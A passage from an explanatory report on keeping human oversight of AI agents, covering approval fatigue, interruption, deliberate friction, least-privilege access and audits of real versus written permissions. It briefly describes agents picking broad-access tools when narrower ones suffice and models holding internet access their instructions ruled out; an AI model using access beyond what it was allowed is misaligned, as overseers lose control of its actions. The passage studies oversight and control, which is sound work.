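Fatigue alone doesn't explain this result, because the group with rules saw fewer prompts, about 11 instead of 18. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't identify the cause. People may have felt that their rules already protected them. But only a "never" rule protects people in advance, and most people hesitated to set one.

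Some evidence suggests that people can still oversee an agent when they individually approve fewer of its actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. Interrupting works for a long coding task, where a person can stop the agent and undo its work, but it is less useful once a valve has let contaminated water through.

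*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests adding deliberate friction, moving people between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and removing incentives to approve by default. The utility could have each engineer run the system by hand for one shift a month, which would also preserve the skills engineers need when the model fails. But these measures take staff time, which the utility may have wanted the model to save.

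### Commercial pressure and actual practice

Commercial pressure to connect AI systems also works against these limits. Stix and colleagues expect that pressure to grow as models improve, even if deployers are careful at first. Developers are also tempted to grant broad access at the start because they can't predict which tools a flexible agent will need.

In practice, software often has far more access than it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their cloud permissions, and a study that found excessive permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. These figures mostly reflect how people configure ordinary software. Agents may add to the problem because they often choose a tool with broad access when a more limited one would do.

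A system's written limits can also differ from its real ones. Anthropic's models, for example, had an internet connection that their instructions ruled out. An audit of the written permissions alone would have missed this, so auditors also have to test the connections.

Organisations sometimes tighten access, at least after an incident, as the AI Security Institute did with internet access in its hacking tests. It's harder to tell whether the 2025 guidance has changed anything at industrial plants, because CISA doesn't require operators to follow it or report whether they do.
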